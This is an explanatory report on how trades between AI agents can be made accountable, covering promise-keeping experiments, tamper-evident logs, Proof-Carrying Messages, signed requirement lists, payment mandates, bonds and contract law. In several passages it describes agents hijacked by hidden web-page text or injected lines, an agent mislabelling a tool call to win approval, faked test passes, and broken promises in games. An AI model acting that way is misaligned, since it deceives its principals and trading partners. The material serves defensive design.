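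| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Partner cooperated | Offered a payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was therefore a good predictor of that agent's next move, whereas one from Mistral was a weak one. Payments were no more reliable across models. Claude and its partner both cooperated after 9 of 16 apologies without a payment, a higher share than after apologies with one. The payments were also a weak test of sincerity, because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points had no further effect.

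Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. In several messages, Claude and Mistral proposed to "cooperate" by choosing the option that the rules defined as defection. The partner loses as much from a misunderstanding as from deliberate cheating, but the remedies differ. A penalty can discourage cheating, but a confused agent needs terms that state clearly which action is required. The study also can't show that apologising changed any agent's behaviour, because the models chose when to apologise.

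Players kept most of their promises to cooperate in an experiment that mainly paired people with a model. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. A single chat before play raised the people's cooperation rate from 49 to 84 percent. When players had said they would cooperate if their partner did, they followed through in 94 to 98 percent of cases. But when they had threatened to punish defection and their partner defected, they carried out the threat only half the time. These follow-through rates combine statements by people and by the model, so they don't show how well GPT-5.2 alone kept its word.

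GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 82 to almost 100 percent of cases, depending on the treatment. In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, the same model nearly always defected. The prospect of future rounds probably explains much of the difference, though the instructions to the model may also have mattered. An agent that sells to a stranger once is closer to the single-round case.

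### From games to trade

The contract from the prisoner's dilemma would also work for the licence trade, at least in theory. Suppose the agents agree that each side that performs collects 110 dollars from the other. If both perform, the payments cancel out and the buyer gains 50 dollars and the seller 40. A seller that took the 100 dollars and kept the licence would lose 10 dollars. A buyer that took the licence without paying would gain 40 dollars, less than the 50 it would gain from an honest trade.

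Contracts depend on someone being able to see who performed and collect the penalty from whoever didn't. In the contract experiments, software did both instantly and at no cost. If collection succeeded only 90 percent of the time, the buyer would pay 99 dollars on average for cheating and come out a dollar ahead. A larger penalty would fix this, but only if the buyer had enough money that could be collected. Software can check every move on a board, but it can't check whether a seller has secretly resold an exclusive licence. The benchmarks therefore show how agents behave when enforcement is nearly perfect, and real contracts are likely to work less well.

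The age of the models probably matters less for simple contracts than for complicated ones. All the models in these experiments are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o, the oldest model, had the lowest average score under contracts, so newer models might do better on the same task. But stronger models may also be better at drafting unfair terms that look fair. The apology study used later models and still found large differences between them, so a recent release date is not enough reason to trust an agent's promise.

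CT-Bench mostly paired each model with itself and tested only two combinations of different models. Two copies of a model may share habits and misunderstandings, which could make agreement easier than it would be between strangers' agents. The players also had no instructions to deceive the judge. The three errors in 1,155 approvals are therefore weak evidence of how the judge would handle a much harder test, such as a seller's agent that hid commands to the judge in its side of the negotiation.

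## What does a signed message prove about what an agent did?

Suppose the seller's agent signs the message "The ten files contain no personal data", and the buyer's agent pays 100 dollars because of it. The files turn out to contain customers' home addresses. Anyone can verify that the seller's key signed the message, but an agent can sign a lie with its own key, as Ghosh points out in *PCM* (2026). The signature also doesn't show whether the agent checked the files, invented the answer or acted on instructions hidden in a web page.

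An agent that can't check such a claim may well accept it. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment with a single model, which adopted a false claim in 54.2 percent of its answers when the claim came first and the model had no way to verify it. With full means of verification, it did so in 4.2 percent. Liu calls the results exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of its tools failed.

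A dispute over the licence could turn on any of four questions, which need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Origin: whose key signed the message? | The signature |
| Receipt: did the message reach the other agent? | That agent's signed acknowledgement |
| Content: is the message true? | A record made by someone other than the sender |
| Authority: could the agent commit its principal to this? | The principal's recorded permission for this action |

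Non-repudiation is evidence that stops a party from denying that it sent or received a message, so it covers only origin and receipt. Even proof of origin can be disputed, because a seller that regrets a deal can claim that a thief used its key. The parties can agree in advance that each owner answers for everything its key signs until it reports a theft. They then need a reliable record of whether the signature or the report came first.

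### A receipt is another fair exchange

Suppose the contract gives the buyer seven days to complain about faulty files. On day six, the buyer's agent sends a signed complaint. The seller's agent reads it, doesn't acknowledge it, and later says that no complaint arrived in time. The buyer can prove that its agent wrote the complaint but not when, because the agent could have written and signed the same message on day nine.

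Swapping the complaint for a receipt is another fair exchange, so the two agents can't guarantee it on their own. Micali's certified e-mail solves the problem with an arbiter. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) relies on social pressure instead. It exposes misbehaving computers in a network whose members don't trust one another, and assigns each member several others as witnesses. A sender that gets no acknowledgement passes its message to the receiver's witnesses, who forward it. If the receiver really missed the message, it can accept it now, but if it stays silent it becomes "suspected", and honest members can refuse to deal with it until it answers. The buyer may still never get its receipt, but a seller that withholds one could lose its other customers. This works only if the seller can't return under a new name.

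The agents could also agree that a notice counts as delivered once it appears in a named log. The seller then can't prevent delivery by not replying, but it has to watch the log. Both sides also need assurance that the log's operator won't remove or backdate entries.

### How a log makes changes visible

A Merkle tree condenses a whole log into one hash, called the root, which changes if any entry changes. For a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈, the operator first hashes these hashes in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) and so on. It then hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and h₅₆ with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get the root.

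Suppose the buyer's complaint is entry 3. The buyer's agent can prove that it is in the log without showing the other seven entries. It gives the seller's agent the complaint and an inclusion proof, which consists of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The seller's agent then does the following:

1. It hashes the complaint to get h₃.
2. It hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. It hashes h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root.

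If the roots match, the complaint is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that leads to the same root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a log with a million entries, it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the root. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, this signature commits the operator to the root and makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the operator later deletes the complaint, the buyer's agent can present the old checkpoint and the complaint's inclusion proof.

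A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show the complaint only to the buyer. To prevent this, readers can require cosignatures from witnesses, who here watch the log rather than its users. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such logs, defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that it has verified a checkpoint's consistency. A witness that saw the log at four entries has h₁₂₃₄ as the old root. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator sends the witness h₅₆₇₈. The witness hashes the two together, and if the result is the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

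One cosignature proves only that the witness who signed has not seen a conflicting version. If the buyer relies on one witness and the seller on another, the operator can show each witness a different log. If there are five witnesses and every reader requires four cosignatures, any two readers share at least three witnesses, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to show the readers different logs.

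None of this makes an entry true. The complaint may be baseless, and a log with honest witnesses will preserve it just as faithfully.

### What the records in PeerReview can expose

In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, every member keeps its own log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. A member attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message, which commits it to its entire log up to that point. The receiver's acknowledgement commits the receiver to its own log in the same way.

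This could catch a seller that grants the same "exclusive" licence to two buyers. The seller's agent might keep two logs, each recording one sale. But both buyers pass the signed hashes they received to the seller's witnesses, who ask for a single log that contains both. If the seller can't produce one, the signed hashes prove that it kept two histories. If it does produce one, the witnesses can run a reference copy of its program on the recorded inputs. A correct program would have refused the second sale, so the outputs won't match. In either case the witnesses have proof they can show to anyone, and the seller is "exposed". An honest member can never be exposed, because nobody else can forge its signatures.

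Haeberlen and colleagues describe several limits of their system. A log records what a member reported, not whether it was true, so a weather station can report a light breeze as a gale and still have a log in perfect order. Two dishonest members can also hide the messages they exchange. If the second buyer is the seller's accomplice and gives the witnesses nothing, the first buyer may never learn of the second sale. The system also detects a fault only after it has affected an honest member, which is too late if the fault was an irreversible payment. Guaranteeing that every fault is eventually detected makes the number of messages grow with the square of the number of members, which limits the system to hundreds of members. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows it to grow much larger.

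Replaying the log requires a deterministic program, but agents built on language models usually make random choices. *AUDITA* (2026), which extends PeerReview's protection against false accusations to AI agents, notes that an earlier system handled randomness by logging the random choices as well as the inputs. AUDITA's records include the random seed and a fingerprint of the model. An auditor would still need a copy of the model, which its developer may refuse to provide. Even a perfect replay would show only that the model produced the recorded answer, which could still be wrong.

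### Messages that carry their evidence

Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, addresses content and authority. In its main example, one company's agent asks another agent to refund $120 on order 81. The requesting agent says that it fetched the order from the company's server, that Alice, a manager, has approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, and that the refund software passed its tests. A hijacked agent could make all of these claims falsely.

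The protocol gives the keys to a separate program, the signer, instead of the agent. The signer also keeps a Merkle log that the agent cannot write to. The agent has to submit each tool call to the signer, which can allow it, refuse it or ask a person. The signer marks each result as reported by either the agent or an independent program, depending on which ran the tool, and the agent can't change this mark.

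The sender attaches the relevant log entries and inclusion proofs to its message. The receiver checks them without contacting anyone and gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if a record that somebody other than the agent made establishes it. It is unproven if there is no evidence, or only the agent's word. It is failed if the evidence is invalid or doesn't support the claim. The receiver then decides on the whole message:

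| What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The 120-dollar request with the record of Alice's approval | Accepted |
| The same request, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | Accepted, but marked unproven |
| The approval record with one altered hash | Rejected |
| A request for 500 dollars with Alice's approval | Rejected, because her limit was 200 |

Much of the difficulty is deciding what a record means. An agent names its own tool calls, so it could ask to read a harmless file, name the call "refund-81-approved" and have Alice approve the call. An early draft of the protocol accepted this as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records, which show the approval, the question Alice answered and the action behind it. An agent can similarly misrepresent test results by running the tests with a command that reports success even if they fail,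 so the protocol accepts only simple commands that start with a known testing program.

Authority comes from a person's recorded approval of exact terms, and an agent can pass on only part of the authority it received. If Alice allows an agent to delegate, it could let a second agent refund up to 150 dollars on order 81. It could not raise the limit to 250 dollars, drop the order number or extend the deadline. The receiver rechecks every permission in the chain. In Ghosh's tests, it rejected all 11 permissions that a faulty signer had wrongly signed. No one can revoke a permission early, so an original approval lasts at most 24 hours. A hijacked agent can still request anything within its limits, including a refund that nobody needs.

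### Ten false messages out of 712

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real test runs, downloads, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false. The table compares the protocol with models of existing ones, including A2A, a standard for messages between agents.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Who sent the message (three protocols) | 682 to 712 |
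| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Whether a person authorised the purchase (AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent) | 504 and 509 |
| Sender, log and authorisation together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The ten that passed all relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passed test, although somebody had since changed the code and the new version had failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, but a record proves only that something happened, and the sender chooses which records to disclose. A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence and by comparing any file it holds with the recorded fingerprint. Ghosh has also designed a version in which the sender must include every record since the event.

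Ghosh wrote the protocol, the benchmark and the models of the competing protocols, so the comparison needs some caution. About 450 of the false messages concern tests, downloads or files, which payment authorisations were never meant to cover. After the receiver accepted 23 of 687 false messages in the first run, Ghosh fixed several flaws in the protocol and reran the test on mostly the same messages. The final figure is therefore a poor guide to how the protocol would fare against an attacker with new ideas. It also missed the target of zero that Ghosh had set in advance.

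The burden on honest senders looks modest. Of 83 honest messages, the receiver accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. A message with one claim takes up about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and checking it takes around a millisecond.

All of this depends on the signer. Anyone who obtains its key can forge messages, permissions and log entries, and witnesses can help only with the log. In a trade between strangers, it matters a great deal who runs the signer. If the seller runs it, the records protect the buyer against a hijacked agent but not against a dishonest seller, who could have the signer record checks that never took place. An independent company could run it instead, but the agents would then have to trust another third party.

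### When the signed version is already wrong

A request can also go wrong inside one principal's own system, before another company's agent sees it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied systems in which a lead agent reads a user's request and passes instructions to two worker agents, and a fourth agent merges their proposals into a decision. At each handoff, an agent may drop a requirement or an attacker may change it. In the licence trade, the buyer's request might lose the word "exclusive" before it reaches the negotiating agent.

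Their remedy is a signed list of requirements. The lead agent copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a rule that a program can check. Ordinary software removes any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, then signs the list. At the end, software checks the decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merging agent gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the system does nothing.

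The study compared this with an unsigned list that had the same checks and a plain structured list that had none. The tasks were artificial and involved access rights, payments and suppliers. The table shows how often each system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

| Model and condition | Structured list, no checks | Unsigned list with checks | Signed list with checks |
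|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 56% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, list altered in transit | 92% | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, line added before signing | 79% | 42% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no attack | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b, list altered in transit | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, line added before signing | 72% | 81% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b, no attack | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| gemma-4-12b, list altered in transit | 100% | 92% | 0% |
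| gemma-4-12b, line added before signing | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Signing stopped every alteration in transit, but the systems did this by refusing to act. They completed none of the attacked tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to block the user would have succeeded. Without an attack, the signed list helped the weakest model. It slightly hurt the other two because the software enforced requirements that the lead agent had copied or translated wrongly.

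The last attack added one line to the request before the lead agent read it, for example to withdraw a requirement. The check on quotations did not help, because the line was now part of the request. In all three models, every harmful decision under a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, it made no harmful decisions in any condition they tested.

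Chen and colleagues then tested checks that run before signing, such as whether the list leaves out a sentence containing the word "must". The checks blocked all the harmful decisions from this attack, but they also refused between 11 and 46 percent of ordinary requests. The researchers took some of the word lists from the attack itself, so a differently worded attack might get through. For an important purchase, it would be safer to show the user the list before it is signed.

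### Records that both sides keep

If each company keeps its own log, an investigator has to reconstruct the deal from those logs afterwards. In several designs from late 2026, the parties share signed records from the start.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline that needs rooms in three competing hotels for stranded passengers. The example uses the AT Protocol, built for social networks such as Bluesky. Each acceptance contains the fingerprint of the exact offer it answers, so a hotel can't change its price afterwards. But even a complete set of signed messages may not reveal that the airline checked only the first offer against its rules and then accepted a revised one. The messages also don't necessarily show whether the hotel set aside any rooms.

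Confidentiality greatly limits what the parties can share. The hotels must not see one another's prices, so the shared record amounts to three private channels, each between the airline and one hotel. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because deleting a record doesn't remove copies others have already received. Eberhardt and Habiba don't claim that shared records work better than separate logs with equally good controls, and they propose an experiment to find out.

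*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes a record with encrypted entries and no central server. The rules for reading the record are sent with it, and each party applies them to the entries it holds. If a party can't decrypt an entry, it gets the answer "unknown". Two parties can also make conflicting entries at the same time. If two buyers both accept an offer of one exclusive licence, the record can mark the licence as "contended", but it doesn't choose a winner. A blockchain would put the two acceptances in order and could reject the later one. Agents give up this service when they do without a common third party.

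In Liu's framework, each person has a permanent ledger that outlasts any one agent, and both parties record their commitments to each other. Routine updates need no reply, but a judgement that changes the state of a commitment needs both signatures. This makes disputes easier to settle, but the exchange of signatures is still unfair because one party holds both signatures before the other does.

A buyer who can see only its own deal could not tell from any of these records that the seller had sold the licence twice. A public register could let the buyer check for another sale before paying, and it would need to list only the file fingerprints and dates of each exclusive licence, not the prices. It would still miss any sale the seller never registered, unless unregistered licences were worthless.

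### Keeping a message private and still accountable

A signed message is also proof to people the sender never meant to reach. If the buyer's agent signs the message "We could go up to 130 dollars", the seller can show it to a rival buyer or bring it up in next year's negotiation. The evidence sent with a message can reveal more than the message itself. With Proof-Carrying Messages, the receiver may learn who approved a request, which tools the agent used and how many entries the log contains. The sender can hide the details of other tool calls, but it can't take back what it has disclosed.

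Agents can make their messages deniable by sharing a secret key. The buyer's agent attaches a tag that it computes from the key and the message. The seller's agent can check the tag but could also have made it, so the tag, like a private contract signature, proves nothing to an outsider. Deniability suits haggling, but it also protects the seller's agent if it lied about personal data while haggling. The requirement lists in the runs of Chen and colleagues carried tags of this kind, which is enough when the same software makes and checks them. A replay with ordinary signatures gave the same verdicts.

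Message franking offers a middle way. Facebook introduced it in 2016 so that people could report abuse in encrypted chats that the company couldn't read. A marketplace that relays messages between agents could use it like this:

1. The seller's agent picks a random string *r* and computes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where *m* is its message. It encrypts *m* and *r* for the buyer's agent and sends *c* alongside without encryption.
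2. The marketplace computes a tag from *c*, the names of both agents and the time, using a key that only it holds. It forwards everything to the buyer's agent.
3. The buyer's agent decrypts *m* and *r* and checks that they give *c*. If they don't, it discards the message.
4. If the message turns out to be a lie, the buyer's agent sends *m*, *r* and the tag to the marketplace, which recomputes *c* and checks the tag.

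The marketplace can't read the message unless the buyer complains. The buyer can't invent a message, because it can't find another pair that gives the same *c*. If the seller leaks the buyer's offer of 130 dollars to a rival, the rival can't verify it.

The marketplace does learn who talks to whom and when. Only the marketplace can check a tag, and it could forge one, so a court would have to trust it. Franking therefore suits complaints that the marketplace can settle, for example by refunding the buyer or closing the seller's account. For anything that might go to court, the agents should sign the contract with an ordinary digital signature and copy into it every statement the buyer relies on, including the one about personal data. The rest of the negotiation can then stay deniable to outsiders.

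## Who is bound when an agent signs, and who pays if it defaults?

Suppose both agents have signed the licence contract, the buyer has paid 100 dollars, and the seller's agent never sends the files. The buyer can prove that a particular key signed the contract. To recover its money, it has to trace the key to an agent, the agent to a principal, and the principal to some money. The chain can break in several places:

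| What went wrong | The seller's defence | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key | A thief signed the contract | Who used the key, and whether the seller had reported the theft |
| Someone manipulated the agent | A web page hijacked the agent | Whether the buyer caused this or should have noticed it |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The seller never allowed that price | What the seller had led the buyer to believe |
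| The principal has disappeared | None, because nobody answers | Whether anyone had identified the principal or taken a deposit |

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying an agent to its owner and its code as well as to a key. The owner passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain, and only the owner's biometrics can activate it. The agent gives each trading partner a zero-knowledge proof that the program it is running matches the registered one. A thief with only the key could not pass these checks. But an agent hijacked by text hidden in a web page would still pass, because the text enters as ordinary input and doesn't change the program. The system identifies the owner but doesn't show whether the owner can pay.

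### Contracts that nobody read

US law has long allowed programs to make contracts. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, part of that state's version of the act, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms.

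Under another section of the Act, a signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, which the official comments say includes the acts of the person's programs. One of their examples is a computer that automatically orders goods when stock runs low. The buyer can prove the link between the signature and the person in any way, including by showing how secure the signing procedure was, and the seller can answer with evidence of forgery. A signature made with a stolen key therefore doesn't automatically bind the key's owner, unless the owner agreed to this beforehand.

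The Act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a program that gave them no chance to correct them. This doesn't help when two AI agents trade, because the right covers only human errors. The ordinary law of mistake governs a program's errors. Even a person who bought the ten files by accident probably couldn't undo the purchase, because the right ends once the person has benefited from it, and the comments treat mere access to information as a benefit.

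UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for governments. The Model Law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an agent's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change the attribution. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law, and the guide extends this to breaches of contract.

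Attribution identifies the person behind an action, but it doesn't determine what that person owes. It also doesn't establish that a message came from a particular person's system, so a claim that the key was stolen must still be decided on the evidence.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

Suppose the seller privately told its agent never to accept less than 80 dollars, and the agent agrees to 70. If the agent were a human employee, a court would distinguish two kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent. Apparent authority comes from the principal's own words or conduct, when these lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If the seller announces on its website that the agent can agree on prices, the buyer can probably hold the seller to 70 dollars. The agent's own claim that it has authority would not be enough.

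These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, as does UNCITRAL's guide. A court could therefore treat the message as the seller's own offer, and the private limit would then matter even less.

A different rule can apply when someone manipulates an agent. Under the Model Law's optional Article 8, the buyer cannot rely on an action by the seller's agent if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller did not expect it. The article covers interference by third parties as well as an agent's own surprising output. If hidden text made the seller's agent offer the licence for 1 dollar, the buyer could not enforce the deal if it had planted the text or should have recognised the price as an error. If the offer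 were 70 dollars, an innocent buyer would have little reason to suspect anything, so the seller would probably bear the loss.

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows how hard it can be to escape a bad bargain made by a program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it changed some passwords, its own trading program lost access to outside prices, which eventually led the exchange's software to buy ether for two customers at the best price on offer. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, when it had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

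The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. The customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, but not about the terms of the contracts. The judges also considered whose knowledge would matter if there had been a relevant mistake, and decided it was the programmer's. They asked whether he had known or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had set out to exploit this. Anything he or the person running the software learned before the contract was formed would also count.

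This test suits B2C2's software, which always gave the same output for the same input, so the court could trace the price to a programmer's decision. A language-model agent may make an offer that nobody chose, and the company that trained the model may know nothing about the deal. If the agent's records show that it detected the other side's mistake, a court would have to decide whether its principal "knew" too. The drafters of the Model Law considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind, but left the question to judges.

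### When an agent makes a false statement

A principal may also have to pay for what its agent says outside the contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that they could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It awarded the customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on.

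The same reasoning could help a buyer whose seller's agent falsely said that the files contained no personal data. But the decision concerned a consumer using a company's own website. A business whose agent could easily have checked the files might find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on the statement. The customer's evidence was a screenshot, and an airline representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". A tribunal can therefore accept an unsigned record, although a signature helps when the other side denies what its agent said.

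Recent legislation takes a similar approach. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), which sets out standard terms for businesses, was still a working draft that the institute had not approved as of May 2026.

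### What a mandate proves

A principal can prevent some disputes by signing a statement of what its agent may do, which payment systems call a mandate. The payment protocol AP2 introduced a chain of three mandates. An intent mandate records what the buyer wants and its limits, a cart mandate fixes the items and the price, and a payment mandate describes the payment and the agent's part in it to the card network or bank. A buyer who is present approves the final cart. If the agent shops alone, the buyer signs the intent mandate beforehand, and the purchase must stay within its terms.

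Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses a similar chain. The card issuer vouches for the cardholder's key, the cardholder signs the limits and names the agent's key, and the agent signs the purchase. Each company sees only the parts it needs, so a merchant can check that it may charge the card without seeing everything the cardholder told the agent.

Suppose the buyer signs a mandate to spend up to 120 dollars on an exclusive licence to the ten files by Friday. Later disputes might go like this:

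| Dispute | What the mandate and purchase record show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer denies authorising a 100-dollar purchase | The buyer's key signed limits that cover it | Whether someone else used the key |
| The agent paid 130 dollars | The purchase broke the limit | Who bears the loss if nobody checked |
| The agent bought a non-exclusive licence | The purchase didn't match the request | Whether the seller should have noticed |
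| The files never arrived | The buyer agreed to pay for them | Whether the seller delivered |

A mandate also affects apparent authority. A seller that has seen the 120-dollar limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend 130. The limit protects the buyer much less if the seller hasn't seen it.

Like the requirement lists that Chen and colleagues studied, a mandate can already misstate what the principal wanted when it is signed, and every signature will still pass verification. Stone (2026) accepts this as a remaining risk in *ATXN*, a proposal for recording deals between agents.

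Recording a limit also doesn't enforce it. In the first version of ATXN, software may log a breach of the limits and let the deal continue. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) instead puts a separate program between the agent and the signing key, much like the signer in Proof-Carrying Messages. The program runs eight checks, including the size of the payment, the remaining budget and whether the agent has paid this recipient before. If an action fails a check, the program asks the owner. This protection fails if the agent can call the signing functions directly.

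### Writing liability into the contract

Even a perfect chain of mandates doesn't set aside money for the victim of a breach. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, argues that existing standards let agents prove their identity, record their actions and pay one another, but none specifies who owes whom when the work is wrong. PACT and ATXN are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and neither is an adopted standard. Sharma knows of no agents or services that trade through PACT.

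Under PACT, the buyer and seller sign a contract that sets the seller's deposit, or bond, and the most the seller can owe. A facilitator holds the payment and the bond, and an independent verifier checks the work. By default the verifier checks every delivery before the facilitator pays, so it has a larger role than the arbiter in an optimistic protocol. If the work fails, the buyer gets back any money still in escrow, and the bond covers losses on money already paid out. If nothing arrives by the deadline, the buyer gets a refund without proving fraud.

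The size of the bond depends on the chance of catching a cheat. Let *P* be the price, *B* the bond, *E* any part of the price paid before the check, and *q* the chance that the system detects and proves cheating in time. A seller that delivers junk saves the cost of honest work, *C*. If caught, it loses the unpaid price and the bond. Honest work is therefore at least as profitable when

*q*(*P* − *E* + *B*) ≥ *C*.

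The facilitator doesn't know *C*, but a sensible seller wouldn't accept a price below its costs. Replacing *C* with *P* and rearranging gives a rule that the facilitator can check:

*B* ≥ *P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*.

For a 100-dollar contract with nothing paid early, the required bond is:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Required bond |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0 |
| 95% | $5.26 |
| 90% | $11.11 |
| 50% | $100 |

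A bond of 10 percent of the price is thus enough only if the system catches about 91 percent of cheats. The rule can also require a larger bond than necessary. In the licence trade, the seller gives up something worth only 60 dollars, so a 20-dollar bond would deter it from cheating at a 50 percent chance of detection. A more serious weakness is that *q* can be set too high. PACT sets *q* to 100 percent if the parties promise to check every delivery, but a verifier that misses half of all bad work would leave the true figure at 50 percent.

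### Passing liability through subcontracts

Agents may hire other agents, so PACT also covers chains of contracts. Suppose Ann's agent hires Ben's for 180 dollars, and Ben's agent hires Carla's and Dev's for 60 dollars each. Carla has posted a 20-dollar bond. The verifier wrongly passes Carla's work and the facilitator pays her, but a later challenge shows that the work was worthless. Ben's delivery fails as a result.

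| Person | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ann | Gets her 180 dollars back from escrow |
| Ben | Has paid 120 dollars, recovers 20 from Carla's bond and is out 100, plus anything he loses from his own bond |
| Carla | Keeps the 60 dollars but loses her 20-dollar bond |
| Dev | Keeps the 60 dollars he earned |

Ben can't tell Ann to wait until he recovers his money from Carla. Without this rule, he could give the work to a company he secretly controlled, let it fail and offer Ann its small bond as her only compensation. The facilitator also keeps Ben's bond until all the subcontracts are final. Before it accepts a subcontract, it checks that its buyer is the seller in the contract above. Otherwise, an attacker could attach a failed job to a competitor's contract and make the competitor lose its bond.

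PACT pays only up to the agreed limit, and only if someone discovers the problem in time. In Sharma's worked example, the challenge period lasts one hour. If a seller resold an "exclusive" licence a month later, its bond would no longer be held. The buyer would have to sue, which requires knowing who the seller is.

### An evidence file for each deal

ATXN tries to make sure that the buyer knows. Each agent has to present a chain of credentials that leads from its own key to the company running it, and from there to the legal identity of its principal. For all but the simplest deals, an outside verifier must confirm that the principal can legally make the contract, and each side names an arbitrator in advance. The record of a full transaction has five signed parts:

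- the principal's request and budget
- the limits on what the agent may do
- the payment authorisation
- a confirmation of delivery, signed by the receiving agent
- the period in which the principal can still revoke the deal.

Stone also makes the principal responsible for authorised actions and the operator, the company that runs the agent, responsible for actions outside the limits. The merchant is responsible for false deliveries and the payment processor for failed payments. In the highest tier, meant for deals above 10,000 dollars or regulated trade, the model's developer may be responsible for a breach that its model demonstrably caused.

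This order can't bind a company that never agreed to it. It could also leave the other side worse off than it would be under the Model Law's default rule. If the seller's agent exceeds its limits, the buyer would normally claim against the seller, which could then claim against the operator. Having the buyer claim directly against the operator helps only if the operator has more money than the seller or is easier to find.

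ATXN, a draft protocol, treats a transaction as ready for independent judgement only if someone other than the two parties has confirmed delivery. This confirmation is valuable, but the protocol can't determine what evidence a court will accept. The customer in the Air Canada case won using a screenshot as evidence. The draft's stated expiry date was 27 October 2026.

### Two companies and a logo

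In 2026 the firms ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and wallets for agents, and Shodai turns agreements into software that tracks each step. The firms say the agents agreed on the price, deadline and acceptance terms, and signed through an ordinary e-signature service. The result was a Ricardian contract, which joins a legal text to matching code.

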